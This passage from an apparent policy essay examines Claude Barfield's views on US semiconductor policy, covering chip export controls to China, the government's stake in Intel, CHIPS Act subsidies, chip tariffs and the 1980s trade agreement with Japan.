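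In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would also collect 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales to China. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) calls for an end to these demands. The demands weaken the argument that the sales should be allowed because they fund research, since Nvidia cannot spend that quarter of the revenue on its next chip.

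### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), published three months after the first controls, argued that Washington was giving up long-term influence over Chinese AI and accelerating China's drive for chip independence. A 2023 article in War on the Rocks also warned that companies can reorganise the chip supply chain over time and create new chokepoints outside the United States, including in China. In testimony to Congress in 2026, Wessner cited a CSIS paper he had written with two colleagues that March, whose title says that allied controls are giving "impetus" to China's localisation drive.

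FDD answers that China's drive to build its own chip industry began before the controls. China set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. So the controls did not start the effort, but they could still have sped it up. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Washington had begun to restrict Chinese technology companies before the 2019 round. The increases fit the critics' account, but they would also fit a long-standing plan to spend more as the industry grew.

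The controls probably changed customers' behaviour more than the government's. Beijing had been paying for Chinese chips for years, but developers who could buy from Nvidia had little reason to use them, because Huawei's processors were slower and most AI software was written for Nvidia's. Once the controls took away Nvidia's better chips, Huawei gained customers who had to report faults in its chips, rewrite their software and fund its next design, which gave it experience that a subsidy cannot easily provide.

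Huawei has also compensated for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, links 384 processors, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable system at the time. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's system but used nearly four times the electricity. It is clever engineering, but hardly evidence that subsidised Chinese research will leapfrog Western technology, as CSIS warns it might, and it uses up processors that Huawei is short of.

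The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* offers a rival explanation, that large gaps in the equipment controls "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress. McGuire (2025), testifying at the same congressional hearing, called controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of America's most powerful tools in technological competition with China. The $38 billion of equipment sales supports the loophole explanation. After 2022, China had a stronger motive to make its own chips, and the West kept selling it much of the equipment it needed. The worst combination may therefore be strict controls on chips and loose controls on the machines that make them, since this gives Chinese chipmakers both captive customers and the tools to serve them.

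Selling more chips to China now may not slow it down. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Beijing's efforts to discourage H20 purchases soon afterwards suggest that it saw the danger of dependence and would accept worse chips to avoid it. It may have learned to do so from years of American restrictions. If so, the critics were right in 2023, but selling more chips, the remedy they proposed, no longer works.

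### The disagreement at AEI

AEI takes no institutional positions, and several of Barfield's colleagues have been much more definite than he has. *US-China* (Scissors, 2026) borrows Lutnick's metaphor for its subtitle, "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab". Scissors accuses Huang and others of failing to grasp that Xi Jinping intends to make China less dependent on the world, and of ignoring its successes so far. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) say that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. Fedasiuk and Torres had called for tighter controls on lithography that April.

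Barfield has not publicly answered them, and he may not disagree. Scissors also expects China to keep working towards independence, and he sees that as a reason not to sell it the chips that would help in the meantime. Barfield had much the same expectation, but the lesson he drew was about what the United States should build. A government could act on both conclusions. Two weeks after the Intel essay appeared, another AEI colleague, Howell (2025), discussed it in *Connecting the Dots on the Chips* but did not mention the remark about export controls. She focused on Barfield's attack on chip tariffs, which he had argued at greater length.

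## Should the United States subsidise or protect its chipmakers?

Barfield criticises tariffs but does not want to leave chipmaking entirely to the market. In the February 2025 essay, he called Intel the country's "putative" national champion, meaning a company that a government backs to compete on the nation's behalf. He then advised the Trump administration on what to do about Intel.

### What went wrong at Intel?

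By Barfield's account, Intel led the industry for decades but missed the market the iPhone created for advanced chips, and then the market for chips to train AI. Government money did not stop its decline. In late 2024 the Biden administration signed an agreement to give Intel about $7.5 billion for new fabs, and within weeks the board fired the chief executive, Pat Gelsinger.

The award was closer to $7.9 billion, according to Intel's own figures. Intel had received at most $2.2 billion of it when Barfield wrote, so the subsidy had hardly had time to succeed or fail.

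Barfield was also wrong to write that Intel brought back Gelsinger, a "former CEO", in 2022. Gelsinger had been Intel's chief technology officer before he left in 2009, and he returned as chief executive in February 2021. He therefore had almost four years to turn the company round, not the three that Barfield gives him.

Barfield says that Intel failed to break into chip manufacturing, but Intel has always manufactured its own chips. Gelsinger's new venture was a foundry business, which would make chips for other companies, as TSMC does. By then, TSMC had already overtaken Intel in manufacturing while Intel's ten-nanometre process was delayed. Intel had planned to introduce the process around 2016 but did not reach large-scale production until 2019.

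### Should Intel give up its fabs?

Barfield wanted the administration to encourage Intel to "hive off" its fabs, either as a separate unit or as a fully independent company. Fabs need enormous amounts of capital, and he thought Intel would have a better chance of regaining its lead in design without them. A split could also help the fabs, though he does not argue this, because a chip designer such as AMD has little reason to trust a factory that belongs to its main competitor.

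AMD tried this remedy in 2009, when it spun off its fabs into a company called GlobalFoundries. It later moved its most advanced products to TSMC and took a large share of the server market from Intel. But in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips because it cost too much. The split worked well for AMD but left the United States with one fewer advanced manufacturer, which makes it an awkward precedent for Barfield, who wants more chips made in the country.

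An independent Intel foundry would start out weak. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that the foundry business had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $6.3 billion came from Intel's other divisions. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the foundry lost $1.9 billion that quarter. A new company with one big customer and losses that large would need outside support, most likely from the government. Intel's current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, says he is talking to "a couple of highly strategic customers" but has not named any.

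Meanwhile, Intel's fabs have become more useful to its chip design business. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that Intel's data-centre and AI revenue grew 78 percent over the year. AI agents need ordinary server processors as well as specialised AI chips, and Tan says his immediate priority is to make enough of them. Without its own fabs, Intel would have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for space in TSMC's factories.

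The recovery is far from secure. Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Intel lost $11.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and that its shares fell as much as 30 percent the day after it published the results.

### The government as a shareholder

On 22 August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. The $8.9 billion purchase price came from awards Intel had already won: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

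The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business. If the shares were trading at $40 by then, the government would pay half price at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore discourages the full separation that Barfield suggested, though Intel could still adopt his milder option of a separate unit within the company.

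Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes how the Commerce Department obtained the stake in Intel, drawing on court documents that *WIRED* reported. A department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's directors recorded that they found the proposed terms unattractive, but approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing the board for giving in to what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

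Immediate payment was good for Intel but made the subsidy a weaker policy tool. Intel no longer had to reach the usual milestones before being paid, and the deal cancelled the government's right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid.

Chris Miller, then a visiting fellow at AEI, had warned against this kind of involvement in *Rewire*, calling it a bad bet to count on the government as an investor or corporate manager (Miller, 2022). Washington has little formal say over Intel, but officials can influence the company without a board seat by threatening its board.

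### Paying TSMC instead

If Intel kept struggling, Barfield wanted the administration to "move with dispatch" and sign contracts with TSMC and other manufacturers. He did not say whether the government would buy chips or help pay for fabs. He acknowledged that Trump disliked foreign subsidies, which suggests he meant helping to pay for fabs. Either would be industrial policy, because the government would be using public money to get more chips made.

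Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, offer some support for turning to a foreign company. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The United States was the exception because it invented the technology, but it too is now trying to catch up in advanced manufacturing.

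Much of Barfield's fallback has happened anyway. TSMC already had a CHIPS Act award of $6.6 billion, and in March 2025 it announced that it would invest $100 billion in Arizona on top of the $65 billion it had already planned. But TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. If war cut Arizona off from the company's engineers there, the American fabs could probably keep running for a while but would struggle to move to newer processes.

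Barfield had separated this security problem from the general case against subsidies three years earlier. In *Does the chip industry need a big-government intervention?*, Tews and Barfield (2022) interviewed Karl Wennberg, a Swedish scholar of innovation policy, while Congress was debating a forerunner of the CHIPS Act. Barfield asked whether the bill held lessons about the state's ability to be entrepreneurial. He then said that nobody could ignore that Taiwan was home to the most advanced chipmaker, and that the security argument "seems different from the pro- or anti-industrial-policy arguments".

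Wennberg agreed that the security point was valid but was much more sceptical of the subsidies. He said that investors had plenty of money for any company with a credible business plan, and doubted that all the new fabs would find customers. He also suggested that countries might need better trade agreements rather than more factories. The AI boom has since proved him wrong about demand for advanced chips, though Intel's foundry has still struggled to fill its fabs.

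### Has the CHIPS Act worked?

Barfield's colleague Derek Scissors gives the fuller defence of subsidies in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (2025). He accepts the usual objections that officials know too little about markets, companies lobby to keep their subsidies, and other industries demand the same treatment. But he thinks that, because of China, the old rule that free trade is always better should become "free trade with reliable partners is always better".

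According to Scissors, China threatens the chip supply because it could attack or blockade Taiwan, or flood the world with subsidised chips until foreign producers close. Private companies did not prepare for such risks on their own. American carmakers, for instance, let themselves depend on Chinese magnets that make up a tiny share of a car's cost.

Scissors calls China the biggest subsidiser in the world. Goldberg and colleagues found that its support for chips was not unusual for the size of its market, but their database of policies misses much of the money that provincial governments provide. They also estimated subsidies indirectly, from costs that looked too low to explain without subsidies, and got a similar result. Even if China subsidises no more than others in proportion to its market, its size could still cause the glut that Scissors fears.

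His main evidence for the CHIPS Act is that annual private spending on building computer and electronics factories rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. He also notes that TSMC's Arizona fab achieves yields comparable to those in Taiwan. He considers it too early to call the Act a "smashing success", but thinks the results justify a modest expansion.

The rise in construction does not show how much investment the Act caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and Intel announced two more in March 2021, before Congress passed the law, although both companies expected help. In *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy*, an essay for the George W. Bush Presidential Center, Clark tries to allow for this by comparing investment with earlier trends. He estimates that subsidised companies will invest about $120 billion more between 2023 and 2026 than they would have otherwise.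 He expects the American share of advanced chipmaking to rise from zero to just over 25 percent.

Clark also calculates that the Act will create about 30,000 factory jobs for at least $32 billion of public money, or more than $1 million per job. That would be a terrible price if the purpose were jobs, but it may be reasonable as insurance against losing Taiwan's chips. If that loss would cost the American economy $1 trillion and the new fabs would prevent a fifth of the damage, the $32 billion would be worth paying as long as the chance of such a loss during the fabs' lifetime exceeded 16 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but they matter much more than the cost per job.

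The insurance is also incomplete, because finished silicon wafers still have to go to plants that cut them up and package the chips, and most of those plants are in Asia. Scissors points out that the American company Amkor is building such a plant in Arizona for this reason. Clark expects the share of America's chips that comes from China and Taiwan to fall by only two or three percentage points.

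Barfield would probably accept much of Scissors' case. They differ mostly in enthusiasm. Scissors wants to expand the programme, while Barfield raised the possibility that further subsidies to Intel would be "fruitless and wasteful".

### Are chip tariffs foolish?

Barfield described Trump's promise of chip tariffs as foolish and dangerous, because the United States will need to import TSMC's most advanced chips for many years. A tariff can push buyers towards American products only if such products exist. Otherwise, a company that needs a $30,000 AI processor pays $7,500 more under a 25 percent tariff, or builds its data centre in another country.

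The administration has acted as if it partly agreed. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exemptions, including consumer electronics, research and, most importantly, American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with little or no tariff paid. At the full rate, buyers would have owed about $36 billion.

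The data-centre exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to review it by 1 July but had not published its report by late August. A study from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large buyers of chips, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but its members would also decide where to build data centres.

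A better argument for tariffs, which Barfield's essay does not consider, is that the threat alone may bring investment. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in September 2026 that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariffs but others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). TSMC made its $100 billion promise a few weeks after Trump's early threats. But its American customers were ordering more AI chips than it could make, so it had good reason to expand without any threat.

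Scissors agrees with Barfield about allies. He would put tariffs or quotas on cheap Chinese chips, which could undercut American producers of older chips, but let reliable partners sell freely. He calls restrictions on better partners misguided unless they stop Chinese goods from arriving through a third country.

### The quarrel with Japan

The United States has tried to protect its chipmakers before. In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over much of the market for memory chips, and in 1985 prices collapsed. Intel stopped making memory that year. Micron, a smaller American producer, asked for anti-dumping duties, and the industry's trade association complained that Japan was keeping foreign chips out. Barfield had just finished three years as a consultant to the US trade negotiators.

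The two governments settled the dispute with the Semiconductor Agreement of 1986. Washington suspended the duties, and in exchange Japanese companies had to respect minimum prices in the American market. The Commerce Department set each company's minimum at its production costs plus a profit of 8 percent. Japan also promised to prevent dumping in other countries. In a confidential letter, it accepted that foreign companies expected to win 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years, about double their share at the time.

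In April 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan had not complied with the two countries' semiconductor agreement, and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market did reach 20 percent at the end of 1992, after the governments had renewed the agreement.

The minimum prices had a serious flaw: they made American computer manufacturers pay more for chips, and the extra money went to Japanese chipmakers. As a simplified example, suppose a memory chip costs $3.70 to make in Japan, including a share of the cost of the fab, but sells for $2.50 in a slump. Adding 8 percent to the cost gives a floor of $4. A personal computer with one megabyte of memory needed 36 of the chips common at the time, so its American manufacturer would pay $54 more. The Japanese producer would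 sell fewer chips, but it would earn 30 cents on each instead of losing $1.20. With a tariff, the US Treasury would have collected the extra money.

Suppose a new Korean company can make the chip for $3.80. It could not have survived at a price of $2.50. But the floor applies only to Japanese companies, so it can charge $3.95, undercut them all and still make a profit. Its costs also fall as it makes more chips. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, cite research by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow finding that the cost of making memory chips fell 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, the Korean chip would cost $3.04 after one doubling, less than the Japanese chip did at the start.

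The history fits this pattern. Bown and Wang report that South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999, and that the higher prices helped new companies enter the market profitably. South Korea also gained share because its government gave Samsung and Hyundai cheap credit and because Micron had licensed some of its technology to Samsung. American computer makers objected to the higher prices, and the governments dropped the price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

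Micron later sought protection from the newcomers' low prices. It filed an anti-dumping case against Korean producers in 1992 and won duties on Taiwanese chips later in the decade. A different part of the US government then prosecuted Samsung, Hynix and the German company Infineon for raising memory prices through collusion. All three pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2004 and 2005.

The subtitle of Barfield's 2003 book *High-Tech Protectionism*, *The Irrationality of Antidumping Laws*, makes clear that he opposes such duties. Chips illustrate the problem well. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so in a slump a company may sensibly sell below full cost as long as the price covers materials and labour. It may also sell cheaply at first because its costs will fall with practice. Anti-dumping law can treat both as unfair, even though a domestic company may legally do the same.

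But protection may have saved Micron, which is now the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory. Although nobody can show that Micron would have failed without help, the possibility is a reason not to conclude that the policy achieved nothing.

Washington also tried subsidies. From 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year to Sematech, a consortium in which 14 American chip companies shared the cost of research. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, presumably because they no longer duplicated one another's work. This saving was efficient, but it also suggests the companies had reason to cooperate without public money, which Sematech stopped taking in the mid-1990s.

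Sematech was less successful at saving American equipment makers. It supported GCA, which made lithography machines, but GCA's owner closed the company in 1993. Clark concludes that neither Sematech nor the agreement with Japan achieved lasting success. American companies did recover, and by 2000 Intel had replaced Japan's NEC as the world's largest chip company by revenue. But Intel did so by selling processors, after it had stopped making the memory chips that the price floors covered.

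### Is Japan a good guide to China?

Japan, unlike China, was an ally that relied on American military protection, and Bown and Wang argue that this reliance is partly why Washington could push it so hard. The Semiconductor Agreement also dealt with imports, so its costs fell directly on American computer makers. Export controls mainly hurt Chinese buyers and the American companies that lose sales to them.

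Both policies can create openings for new competitors, as the price floors did for Samsung. South Korea was also an ally, so its success took some sales from American companies but did little harm to American security. The newcomers that gain from export controls are Huawei and other Chinese companies, so the same side effect is much more serious. But Samsung could buy foreign machines and license foreign designs. Goldberg and colleagues think China's weaker access to such technology explains why it has struggled to reach the frontier despite having policies much like its neighbours'.

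The 1980s are a closer match for the chip tariffs, which would again fall mostly on allies, this time Taiwan and South Korea. In 1987 the Reagan administration could choose goods for its tariffs that Americans could easily buy elsewhere. Buyers of the most advanced chips have almost no other suppliers, so a broad tariff without the present exemptions would raise costs for American AI companies, much as the price floors did for computer makers.
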